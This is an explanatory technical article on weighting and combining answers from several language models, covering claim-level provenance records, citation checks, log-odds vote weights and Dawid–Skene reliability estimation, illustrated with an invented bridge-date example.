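# Weighting the outputs of several language models by source reliability and provenance

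## What a reviewing system has to decide

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to questions or instructions. Different models often give different answers to the same question. A reviewing system is a program that combines several of those answers into one, either a reply for the person who asked or a judgement such as "correct" or "incorrect". It often contains a language model itself. The answers seldom deserve equal credit, and neither do the documents that some of them rely on.

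The main reason to ask several models is that they fail on different questions. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, put 1,560 test questions to nine small models, none with more than 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The best model answered 75.0% correctly. A hypothetical chooser who picked the right answer whenever any of the nine had given it would have scored 94.3%. A plain majority vote scored 63.0%, twelve points worse than the best model alone. The results imply that on roughly a third of the questions at least one model had the right answer but that answer was not the clear favourite, and on those questions the vote succeeded 6.2% of the time. A weighted rule that also considered how each model's answers varied over repeated tries scored 76.9%.

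These figures come from small models and mostly multiple-choice questions, and a pool of large current models would produce different ones. But whatever the models' size, several weak ones that agree can outvote a strong one.

### Votes, scorers and merging models

The simplest reviewing system counts votes. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) describes majority voting as simple, transparent and easy to reproduce, but notes that it assumes every model deserves the same weight and that the models' errors are independent. Weighted voting drops the first assumption by letting some votes count for more. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, object to both assumptions because models differ in quality and their answers are correlated.

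*The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes two alternatives to counting votes. In one, a separately trained scorer scores each candidate answer and keeps the highest-scoring one. In the other, a language model reads all the candidates together and either picks one or writes a final answer from them.

A merging model's options depend heavily on its instructions. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) prints instructions that require the model to use only what the candidate answers explicitly state and to add no outside facts. If the candidates disagree and nothing in them settles the matter, the model must leave the claim out or mark it as uncertain. A model following these rules never opens a document to check a claim.

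Systems of all these kinds are used in answer engines (search services that reply in prose, with links), in research assistants that search at length and write a report, and in panels of models that grade other models' work. OpenRouter sells access to many firms' models, and its product page, *Fusion Router*, describes a service that sends one question to a panel of up to eight models, each able to search the web. A judge model compares the replies without merging them, and lists where they agree, where they contradict each other, what only some of them covered and what they all missed. The model that received the user's request then uses this list to write the final answer. By default, that model is also the judge. OpenRouter says that using the default panel of three costs roughly four to five times as much as a single reply.

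Microsoft's research assistant, Researcher, has a similar mode named Council. The company's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a judge model summarises where the two agree, where they diverge and what each contributes alone. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, Council is available only to customers in an early-access programme. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes software in which several models can grade the same piece of work. Under the default rule in AISI's *Model Grading*, each model grades independently, and a grade is accepted only if more than half of the panel gives it. If a model's output is unreadable, its vote is lost but the number of votes required stays the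 same, so the work may be left without a grade.

### Two layers

Some models answer from training alone. Others answer after retrieval, in which software fetches documents from the web or a private collection and adds them to the model's input. A reviewing system therefore faces two layers of sources, the models themselves and the documents that some of them were given.

A source is anything that supplies a claim, in either layer: a model, a document, or the person or body that published the document. A claim is a single statement, extracted from a longer answer, that a reader can check by itself. Extracting one involves supplying missing context as well as splitting sentences. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of an answer about penguins in which a citation follows the single word "tallest". A reader can't check that word by itself, so the claim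 the cited document must support is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and what it passed through, for instance from a measurement to a press release to a news page to a model's answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds by how the origin is known. Claimed provenance is what a text states about its own origin, such as "according to the national statistics office", which anyone can type. Role-based provenance is a message's place in the conversation, such as the slot for a search tool's output. Authenticated provenance is an origin that somebody has established outside the text.

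Suppose someone asks five models what year a bridge opened. Models A, B and C answer 1931, while D and E answer 1934. The correct answer is 1934.

A plain majority vote gives 1931, three to two, and AISI's more-than-half rule would also accept it. A merging model that isn't allowed to use outside facts couldn't resolve the disagreement, so it would drop the date or flag it. That is safer than giving a wrong year but not much help to the person who asked.

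A, B and C each retrieved a page that gives 1931, and all three pages took the date, directly or through other pages, from one document. Each vote contains only a year and a model's name, so counting the votes can't reveal this shared source. It also can't show whether D and E are independent of each other.

### Three questions about a source

A reviewing system has to decide how often a source is right (reliability), whether the evidence it cites supports the particular claim (support), and whether it adds anything that the other sources did not already contain (independence). A source can do well on any one of these and badly on another. People probably confuse them because, in ordinary speech, all three are expressed as "can I trust it?"

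*SEVA* (2026) illustrates citation checking with a claim that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, when the cited text reports 500 volunteers from 8 nations. Suppose the cited text is the study's own published report, by a team with an excellent record. The report is highly reliable, but it doesn't support the claim because it gives a different number of countries.

In another version of the example, the claim is changed to 8 countries and there are two more sources, both imaginary. The first is a news site that reprinted the team's press release, which was itself copied from the published report. The reprint supports the claim word for word and is about as likely to be right as the report, but it adds nothing for anyone who already has the report. The second is a blogger with a patchy record who went back to the raw data and recounted the countries. The blog also supports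 the claim, and although it is less reliable than the news site, it adds information because the count is new.

**Reliability** is how often a source is right on questions of a given kind; Kawada and Kellis define it as the probability that the answer a source supplies is valid. The kind of question matters. In the pool that Rozza and colleagues tested, one of the weakest models overall was the best at school arithmetic problems.

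Two other properties are easily mistaken for reliability. Authority is a source's standing, which is higher for a ministry than for an anonymous forum. It is a cue to reliability, often a good one, but not a measurement of it. Confidence is the probability of being correct that a model or rule assigns to its own answer, and it can be far off. The weighted rule of Rozza and colleagues gave its verdicts an average confidence of 0.991, but 76.9% of them were correct.

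**Support** is a relation between a claim and a piece of evidence, regardless of whether the claim is true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) instructs human raters not to consider whether the source document is correct or trustworthy, which it treats as a separate task. *RARR* (2022) goes further and has raters mark a sentence as supported if any piece of evidence supports it, even when another piece contradicts it. Both rules are sensible because they let raters answer a narrow question consistently, but a false claim can pass under either rule if some document contains it.

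A reviewing system also has to decide whether a linked page supports the statement that cites it. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of public answer engines and research agents, found that models often cited an irrelevant page even when a supporting page was available.

**Independence** is the hardest of the three to judge from the answers alone. For the purpose of combining evidence, two sources are independent if, once the correct answer is fixed, knowing one source's answer gives no further clue to the other's. Suppose two sources are each wrong one time in ten. If they are independent, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred, and they will agree on the same wrong year less often still. If one copies the other, both will be wrong one time in ten, always with the same wrong year. Kawada and Kellis show that an ideal reasoner would add up the evidence from two independent sources, regardless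 of the order in which it arrives, but would learn nothing from a second source that is perfectly correlated with the first.

For documents, *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) turns this into a working rule. The grader groups the cited sources by "evidence root", the act of reporting or measuring that produced the evidence. A repost and its original share a root, as do two pages that republish one press release, or several queries against one dataset. Accounts by two reporters who each interviewed witnesses of the same event have separate roots, because each account can serve as a check on the other. The citations pass if they span at least two roots. The pages behind A, B and C share a single root, so they would fail.

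A list of web addresses is a poor substitute for this sorting. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared what different answer engines cited in reply to the same prompts on one day in June 2026. In 84.9% of the 73 pairs of answers, the two engines cited no address in common, and in 60.3% they cited no website in common. The comparison covers only addresses, not where the pages got their content, so it doesn't show that the engines drew on separate evidence. Three pages on three sites can repeat one document, and that document may itself be an earlier model's answer, which would make the support circular.

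The main question in the bridge case is whether the three pages behind A, B and C are independent. The pages do give 1931, so the citations support the date, and the sites may have good records. In the reviewing mode that gauravanand describes for Researcher, a second model checks the first one's draft for the reliability of its sources, its completeness and whether each key claim is grounded in a citation. These checks are useful, but 1931 could pass all of them. In Fusion Router, the judge has web search and could look into where the three pages got their date, but the documented procedure has no step for this, and whatever all or most of the panel agrees on is "treated as higher-confidence consensus". Replacing a vote with a judge doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found that agreement among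 agents relying on the same evidence could pass for independent confirmation under both majority voting and a judge's review.

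## Recording where each claim came from

To check what a vote is based on, a reviewing system has to record where each claim came from while the models are answering. Afterwards it is often too late, because web pages change, repeated searches return different results, and firms update models without renaming them.

### The claim record

The first step is to split each answer into claims. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this and then compare every claim with every document separately, labelling each pair "support", "contradict" or "irrelevant". Older methods usually pool the documents and, as in *RARR*, accept a claim if one document supports it. In the team's worked example, each of an answer's six claims has a supporting document, so a pooled check gives the answer a perfect score, even though other documents contradict four of the claims.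 The separate labels can also be wrong. On 2,293 test cases, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found about 90% of the conflicts, although 28 of the 50 errors the team examined came from faults in the test data.

For each claim, the system then stores what the model was, what it received and what it relied on. Here is a record for model A's answer, with details as imaginary as the bridge:

| Field | Entry |
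|---|---|
| Claim | The bridge opened in 1931. |
| Model and version | Model A, September 2026 version, web search on |
| Prompt | "What year did the bridge open?" |
| Time of answer | 5 October 2026, 10:14 |
| Documents retrieved | Four pages, with a saved copy of each; the answer cites page 2 |
| Supporting passage | "The bridge opened to traffic in 1931." (page 2, third paragraph) |
| Publisher and date | A regional travel site, May 2019 |
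| Document or memory | Page 2 contains the date; unknown whether the model took it from there |
| Does the page exist? | Yes |
| Does it contain the passage? | Yes, word for word |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Yes |
| Did the page observe the fact or repeat it? | Repeated it, without naming a source |

The record should include the prompt because a question that mentions 1931 can easily lead a model to answer 1931. The publisher's name only identifies the page, and rating the publisher is a separate step. If model A had answered without retrieval, the fields for documents, passage and publisher would be empty and the origin would be "memory", meaning whatever the model retained from training. Software should fill in these fields from the search log, because a model's own account of where it got a date is only what Kawada and Kellis call claimed provenance.

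The record should list every page the search returned, including those the answer doesn't cite. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 171,264 conversations that 613 people had with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a recent model from each firm. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by a page that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. If the record kept only the citations, those claims would wrongly appear to come from the model's memory. The team found no support in any page for at least another 15% to 20% of claims.

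### Does the cited page exist?

The checks at the bottom of the record are ordered by how long they take. A program can test whether a page exists in about a second, but a person may need an afternoon to find out how the page's author knew the date.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published an early comparison of AI search tools, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in Columbia Journalism Review. Its researchers gave eight tools an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. According to eWeek's *Musk's Grok 3 '94% Inaccurate'* (2025), more than 60% of the responses contained incorrect or misleading citations, with error rates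 of 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3. TechStory, a technology news site, reported that 154 of the 200 links from Grok 3 were broken. The task was to identify an article from its text, so these figures don't show how often a citation supports a claim, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

A cited link may be broken because the page has gone offline or because the model invented the address. To tell these cases apart, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, searched for each page that failed to load in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. An archived copy showed that the page had existed. If there was no copy, the model had probably invented the address. Across ten models and research agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5% to 18% of addresses failed to load, and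 3% to 13% also had no archived copy. The archive is incomplete, so some of the supposedly invented pages may have existed.

Citing more pages didn't make the citations more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research mode gave about 113 web addresses per question, and 13.3% of them appeared to be invented, the highest rate. OpenAI's research agent gave about 41 per question, and 3.5% appeared to be invented.

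Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Amani and colleagues applied the same categories to newer ones and put invented addresses at 1% to 2%. The two studies used different questions, so the difference between their results isn't a precise measure of progress, but invented addresses do seem to be getting rarer. They are also fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs the existence check while they write, the share of broken links fell at least sixfold. A weaker model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged.

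References to papers and books are harder to check, because many have no link. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that academic references follow rigid patterns, which a model can imitate without any document behind them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that one common result is a real author's name attached to a title nobody published. Expert reviewers don't reliably catch these. Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that an investigation claimed to have found more than 100 invented citations in papers the conference had accepted.

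Some false references are distorted versions of real ones. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined a KPMG report of October 2025. Only five of the report's 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, by GPTZero's count, which is reprinted in Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*. Another 28 belonged to a real source but had a reworded title or false details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to settle. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, but the Financial Times also verified the errors, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement remains unconfirmed. A check that requires an exact match would reject all 28 distorted references, and a loose one would accept them without flagging the errors. It's better to store the reference as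 the model wrote it next to the one the search found.

### Does the page support the claim?

A program can search a page for the passage only if it can open the page. On the larger of Rao and colleagues' two question sets, between 6.6% and 17.0% of addresses, depending on the model, blocked the program, and most of these belonged to academic publishers. Automated checking therefore fails more often on journals than on ordinary websites. A rule that marked down unreadable pages would shift weight away from some of the best sources, so the record needs a separate entry for "could not read".

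Another language model usually judges whether a page supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives instructions for this judge. It compares the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim with the page, then gives 1 if the page supports them and 0 if the page contradicts them, omits them or leaves them impossible to verify. A separate question covers relevance, since a page about the right bridge with the wrong year is relevant but doesn't support the claim. Judges in that study disagreed about relevance most often in such cases, partly because the wording of the relevance question overlapped with that of the support question. A single 0 is too coarse for a claim record because it covers both a page that gives 1934, which is evidence against a claim of 1931, and a page that gives no date, which isn't evidence either way.

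Citations fail to support their claims much more often than they fail to exist. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) put unsolved biomedical research questions to AI models and checked 4,649 of their citations, all to papers or trials that exist. The cited work supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong work in the remaining 15.9%. With a second judge model, the last figure was 10.6%, so the choice of judge matters quite a lot.

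*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In mid-September 2026 the team submitted 3,611 health questions and split the resulting Overviews into 24,060 statements. About half had citations that the team could check, and a classifier found support in the cited pages for 47.1% of those. The classifier was stricter than human coders, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% interval 45% to 69%). One Overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which appeared in none of the cited pages. Of all the statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation.

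No single rate of unsupported claims carries over to other systems. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues cite a study of simpler, non-medical questions that found 11% of claims were unsupported. The rate depends on the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the judge.

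It's also unclear how well support predicts truth. Agnoli and colleagues graded the Overviews against lists of points that physicians had written. The grades were unrelated to the share of supported statements, and Overviews without any citations did about as well as the rest. However, 89% of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost were for omissions, which a support check can't detect. Amani and colleagues compared individual claims, which is closer to what a reviewing system does. On ChatGPT, claims that the attached citation supported averaged 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy, and claims with no support anywhere averaged 2.84. A language model gave these scores, so they are rough, but a missing source seems to be a reason for caution.

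In the final check, the reviewer works out how the page's author knew the date. A newspaper reporter at the opening saw it happen, while a travel writer decades later repeated what someone else had written. The reviewer looks for signs of first-hand knowledge, such as a dated eyewitness report or a measurement, and for phrases like "according to". The Tow Center found that AI search tools cited syndicated and copied versions of news articles, so even a page that reads like first-hand reporting may be a copy. If the page names its source, the record should include that name, because tracing the date to its origin starts there. Only this check gives any hint of a problem with the pages behind A, B and C.

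### When the source comes after the answer

A cited document can support an answer without having played any part in producing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* gives the example of a model that receives a document naming Berlin as the capital of Germany. The model may take the answer from the document and cite it, or recall the answer from training and then cite the document because it agrees. The output is the same either way. The paper calls the second case post-rationalization. It counts a citation as faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

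To test for this, the experimenters took short phrases from answers by Command R+, a model trained to cite documents, pasted each phrase into a different document, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison with what the model cites when nothing is planted, which the original lacked. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed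 the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary.

With relevant but uncited documents, the citation moved for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions that draw on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a set that draws on the wider web. Documents that the first answer had cited for another sentence were still cited somewhere in the answer every time, even without planted words, so the earlier figure of 55% probably overstates the effect. The 57% figure doesn't have that problem. It may be higher than Khan and Bhuyan's figures because the models differ or because the teams counted differently. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same small model by rewarding correct answers, but the training didn't make the citations any more faithful.

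These experiments show that models choose citations partly by matching words. The answers did not necessarily come from memory, since Qwen may well have read the Ledger article and then cited the wrong page.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, twice on each question, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much more or less likely the model became to start a citation. Much of the effect came from whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components involved, the model supplied over 90% of the citations it had previously missed, while its answers hardly changed. So in this model, at least, the decision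 to cite can run separately from the production of the answer. The main experiments used short questions about single facts, and larger models may work differently.

Whether A read the page before or after it arrived at 1931 matters a great deal for judging independence, though it may not matter much for judging whether the date is right. If A, B and C all got 1931 from the same training text and each then found a different page that gave the same date, the record would list three documents even though the answers had one shared origin.

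A reviewer also cannot assume that a correct answer came from the search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news, which was too recent for their training. With search off, the chatbots still chose the correct answer from five options 51% to 61% of the time, compared with 89% to 97% with search on.

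A more direct test is to change the cited document. According to *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a model that relied on a document should change its statement or turn to other evidence if the relevant information in that document changes. For model A, software would change 1931 to 1928 in the saved copy of page 2 and ask again. An answer of 1928 would show that A follows the page. If A still answered 1931, the date probably came from memory or from one of the other three pages. Each test takes at least one more run, so it makes sense mainly for claims that the final answer depends on.

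### PROV and C2PA

Two public standards define formats for this kind of record. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published one of them, the PROV data model, in 2013. PROV describes provenance in terms of entities (such as a page or a claim), activities (such as a model's run), agents (the people, organisations or software responsible) and the relations between them. In the bridge case, model A's run *used* page 2 and *generated* the claim "the bridge opened in 1931".

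PROV has a separate relation for recording that one entity *was derived from* another, and use alone doesn't imply derivation. After-the-fact citation needs this distinction. The search log is enough to record that A's run used page 2, but recording that the claim was derived from page 2 requires something like the altered-page test. PROV also has special kinds of derivation for quotations and primary sources, which suit the passage check and the check on who observed the fact. However, it has no built-in signatures, so anyone can put anything in a PROV record.

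The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, develops Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to a file, most often an image or a video. A credential can list the device or program that made the file, later edits, any use of generative AI and the earlier files that went into it. It also contains a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, which no longer matches if somebody alters the file. The signer signs the credential with a private key, and a certificate links that key to a named organisation or product.

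Suppose the travel site signs page 2 in this way. A valid signature shows that the holder of the site's key signed this exact page and that nobody has changed it since. The page can still be wrong about the bridge, which opened in 1934. C2PA's specification leaves readers to judge whether the content is true. A missing credential shows even less, because many platforms strip such data from uploaded files. The signature also doesn't cover a sentence that model A writes after reading the page, so connecting that sentence to the page still depends on the claim record.

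## Estimating each model's reliability and turning it into a weight

The claim record shows what each model relied on. To combine the five answers into one, a reviewing system also needs a weight for each model's vote, and the obvious basis is the model's reliability. If someone has already measured the reliabilities, a short calculation gives the best weights. Usually no one has, so the system must estimate the reliabilities from the answers.

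### Known reliabilities

A group choosing between two options is most likely to be right if each member's vote has a log-odds weight, which is proportional to log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that member's chance of being right. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) derived this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* for groups of people, such as the heads of a firm's departments, who want the same outcome but may differ in how well they judge. Shapley and Grofman also proved it in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*. Their proof assumes that members choose independently and that the two options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes.

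The rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Evidence multiplies the odds of one hypothesis against another by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first than under the second. Suppose the bridge opened in either 1931 or 1934, with even odds, and model D is right 85% of the time. D answers 1934 with probability 0.85 if that is the true year and 0.15 if the true year is 1931, so an answer of 1934 multiplies the odds for 1934 by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. If the models err independently, every other vote multiplies the odds by its own ratio, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each model then adds log(π / (1 − π)) to its side, where π is its reliability.

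With invented reliabilities for the five models and natural logarithms, the weights are:

| Model | Answer | Reliability | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1931 | 0.70 | 0.847 |
| B | 1931 | 0.70 | 0.847 |
| C | 1931 | 0.70 | 0.847 |
| D | 1934 | 0.85 | 1.735 |
| E | 1934 | 0.75 | 1.099 |

The totals are 2.54 for 1931 and 2.83 for 1934, so 1934 has the higher total. The difference of 0.29 corresponds to odds of about 1.34 to 1 for 1934, or a probability of 57%.

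Simpler weights would not have given this result. Adding up the reliabilities gives 2.10 for 1931 and 1.60 for 1934. Subtracting 0.5 from each reliability first, so that a model no better than a coin toss gets zero weight, produces a tie at 0.60. The log-odds weight rises faster near the top of the scale, where a few points of reliability remove a large share of a model's errors. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the errors and adds 0.75 to the weight, whereas going from 0.70 to 0.75 adds only 0.25.

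This result is sensitive to small changes in reliability, though. If A, B and C were each right 72% of the time, the two years would be almost exactly tied, and at 73% the wrong year would win. A test of 100 questions measures a reliability of 70% only to within about nine points either way, and getting within two points takes roughly 2,000 questions. A model that answered all 20 questions on a small test correctly would have a measured reliability of 1 and an infinite weight. Rozza and colleagues prevent this by capping reliability at 0.98, which limits each model's weight to 3.89 when there are two candidate answers.

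Ai and colleagues proved that, under the independence assumption, no other way of combining the same answers is right more often than the weighted vote, including rules that don't add up weights. If all the models are equally reliable, the best rule is a plain majority vote. They also showed that the weighted vote beats the best single model unless that model's weight is at least as large as all the others combined. D's weight is 1.73 and the other four add up to 3.64, so D would have to be right more than 97% of the time before it made sense to ignore the others.

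### Several candidates and negative weights

For more than two candidate answers, the weight becomes w = log(πm / (1 − π)), where m is the number of rival answers. The formula assumes that when a model is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the m rivals, so each has probability (1 − π) / m. Dividing the probability of a correct answer, π, by the probability of a particular wrong answer gives πm / (1 − π). With only one rival, m = 1 and the formula is the same as before.

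A model that does no better than random guessing has a reliability of 1 / (m + 1) and a weight of zero. A model that is right 40% of the time has a weight of 0.69 on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. On yes-or-no questions, the same 40% gives a weight of −0.41, so the rule counts the model's "yes" as evidence for "no". Negative weights do occur in practice. Rozza and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.23 for their weakest model, where guessing would score 0.25. That gives a weight of about −0.11, which is too small to matter much, and the model's true reliability could easily be above chance.

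The choice of m can change which answer wins. It adds the same amount, log m, to every model's weight, so a larger m favours the answer with more votes. In the bridge calculation m was 1 because the models gave only two years. If the reviewing system allowed for a third possible year that no model had proposed, m would be 2, and 1931 would win by 4.62 to 4.22. This adjustment makes sense for independent models, because when there are many ways to be wrong they will rarely make the same mistake, so three matching answers are strong evidence. But A, B and C did make the same mistake, because their pages took the date from one document, and the formula doesn't account for shared sources.

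For an open question, such as one asking for a date, somebody therefore has to decide how many wrong answers were plausible. Rozza and colleagues count only the answers that at least one model gave. On multiple-choice questions, counting all four printed options instead changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, which was within the noise. They didn't run a similar check on open questions.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

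In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how often several observers are wrong when nobody knows the right answers. Applied to language models, with one reliability per model, it works like this:

1. Give every model the same starting reliability, say 0.6, and use the log-odds rule to work out a probability for each candidate answer to each question. In this first round the probabilities simply follow the vote count.
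2. Score the models against these provisional answers. A model's new reliability is the average probability of the answers it gave.
3. Turn the new reliabilities into weights and recalculate the probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this kind of procedure expectation–maximisation, or EM. The original version estimates a confusion matrix for each observer, which is a table of how often the observer gives each answer for each possible true answer. Unlike a single number, this table can represent a grader that often passes bad work but seldom fails good work.

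Agreement rates alone can be enough to estimate each model's reliability. Suppose A, D and E have reliabilities of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.75, and err independently on a long series of questions with two possible answers each. A and D agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64% of the questions. By the same arithmetic, A and E agree on 60%, and D and E on 67.5%. Someone who knew only these three percentages could work backwards to the three reliabilities. The only other solution is 0.30, 0.15 and 0.25, which a reviewer can rule out by assuming that the models are better than chance.

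Agreement alone isn't enough to estimate the reliability of two models, because it gives one agreement rate for two unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene method to two language models that classify how programmers used AI. It supplies the missing information with 400 human labels, which set the starting values, and a prior that each model is usually right.

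The method used to score reliability also affects how much weighting helps. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which three, five or seven annotators vote on each item and some of them are adversarial. Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote. With three annotators, a simpler rule that also weighted them by reliability did no better than the majority vote. The paper attributes this to the consensus used to score the annotators, which was wrong on a fifth of the items and to which each annotator had contributed a third of the votes. Even adversarial annotators therefore scored well, and the weights came out nearly equal. Without adversarial annotators, Dawid–Skene's advantage over the majority vote shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. The simulated votes were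 independent, as Dawid–Skene assumes, so these results don't show how well it works when models share errors.

### When most of the models share an error

Dawid–Skene can fail badly when they do. Suppose the five models again answer a long series of questions with two possible answers each. A, B and C copy every answer from the same reference site, which is right 70% of the time. D and E work independently and are right 85% and 75% of the time. The method starts from 0.60 for everyone, and its estimates then change as follows:

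| Model | True reliability | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (each) | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| E | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

In the first round, A, B and C win every disagreement by three votes to two or four to one, so the provisional answers mostly match theirs and their scores rise. D and E lose points whenever they correct one of the site's mistakes. With the new weights, the provisional answers match A, B and C even more closely. By the end, the method treats the reference site as infallible and scores D and E only by how often each agrees with it, so D, the best model, ends up well below the three copiers.

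D and E together contradict A, B and C on about 22% of the questions and are right on 88% of those. Yet the final weights decide every one of these questions in favor of A, B and C. More questions would not help, because three models that always agree look exactly like three models that are always right. If the five models had erred independently, enough questions would have brought the estimates close to the true values.

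*ExeCRE* (2026) describes the danger in a different setting. It uses Dawid–Skene to rate several AI-written programs by comparing their outputs, and notes that the reliable programs may be the minority when several others share a systematic mistake. It therefore doesn't define the majority output as correct, but it still assumes that the programs err independently given the true class of each input.

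The most direct protection is to test the models on questions with known answers. Even a hundred would show that A, B and C are right far less than 100% of the time.

### Rozza and colleagues' jury

Rozza and colleagues directly tested whether this kind of estimation works on language models, using nine of them. They likened their rule to a jury judging how credible each witness is, rather than an electorate counting votes. They estimated one reliability per model on half the questions, without using any correct answers, then fixed the weights and scored the other half. They repeated this for ten different splits.

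Two changes raised accuracy from 63.0% with a majority vote to 76.9%. The first was keeping each model's whole distribution of answers. The system drew eight answers per model and divided the model's weight among them by frequency. If model A gave 1931 five times and 1934 three times, five-eighths of its weight would go to 1931 and three-eighths to 1934. With equal weights for all nine models, this raised accuracy by 8.4 points, to 71.4%. Extra sampling doesn't explain the gain, because reducing each model's eight answers to its most common one left the equal-weight vote at 63.1%. The second change, weighting the models by estimated reliability, added the remaining 5.5 points.

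The estimated reliabilities also worked about as well as reliabilities calculated from the answer key, which gave the same rule a score of 76.2%. The difference was too small to show that either method is better.

The combined answer beat the best single model, Qwen2.5-3B, by about two points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.6. Most of this advantage came from 120 school arithmetic problems, where the combined answer was 20 points ahead. Qwen2.5-3B scored 57.5% on these problems, while OLMo-2-1B, one of the weakest models overall, scored 74.2%. Letting Qwen2.5-3B also answer each arithmetic problem eight times, and taking its most common answer, cut the overall advantage to 1.6 points. On the two largest question sets, with 600 questions each, the combined answer and Qwen2.5-3B were practically level, because Qwen2.5-3B was the best model for those questions and the others had little to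 add.

This suggests estimating each model's reliability separately for each kind of question. When the team did so, accuracy rose to 77.3%, a small gain given how differently the models ranked on arithmetic and multiple choice.

The team also worked out when unlabelled answers are enough to determine the reliabilities. Some of the questions must have at least three fixed candidate answers, and at least three models must be better or worse than random guessing. With only two candidates, a pool of good models produces the same pattern of agreement as a pool whose models are wrong as often as the good ones are right. A third candidate makes it possible to tell the two pools apart, because correct answers always match while independent wrong answers can differ.

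The proof measures how far each model's answers depart from an even spread over the K candidates. For any three models i, j and k, it multiplies these departures together for each candidate, adds up the products and averages the sums over the questions. Dividing this average by the corresponding average for i and j alone gives (K − 2) / K times the skill of model k, where skill is 0 for a model that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect model. When K is 2, the ratio is zero whatever the skill of model k, so it can't be used to estimate that skill.

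The guarantee holds only if the models err independently and each model is equally reliable on every question. It could apply to the bridge question despite its two candidates, because a system can estimate the reliabilities on other questions. But it can't apply to A, B and C if they regularly copy from the same source.

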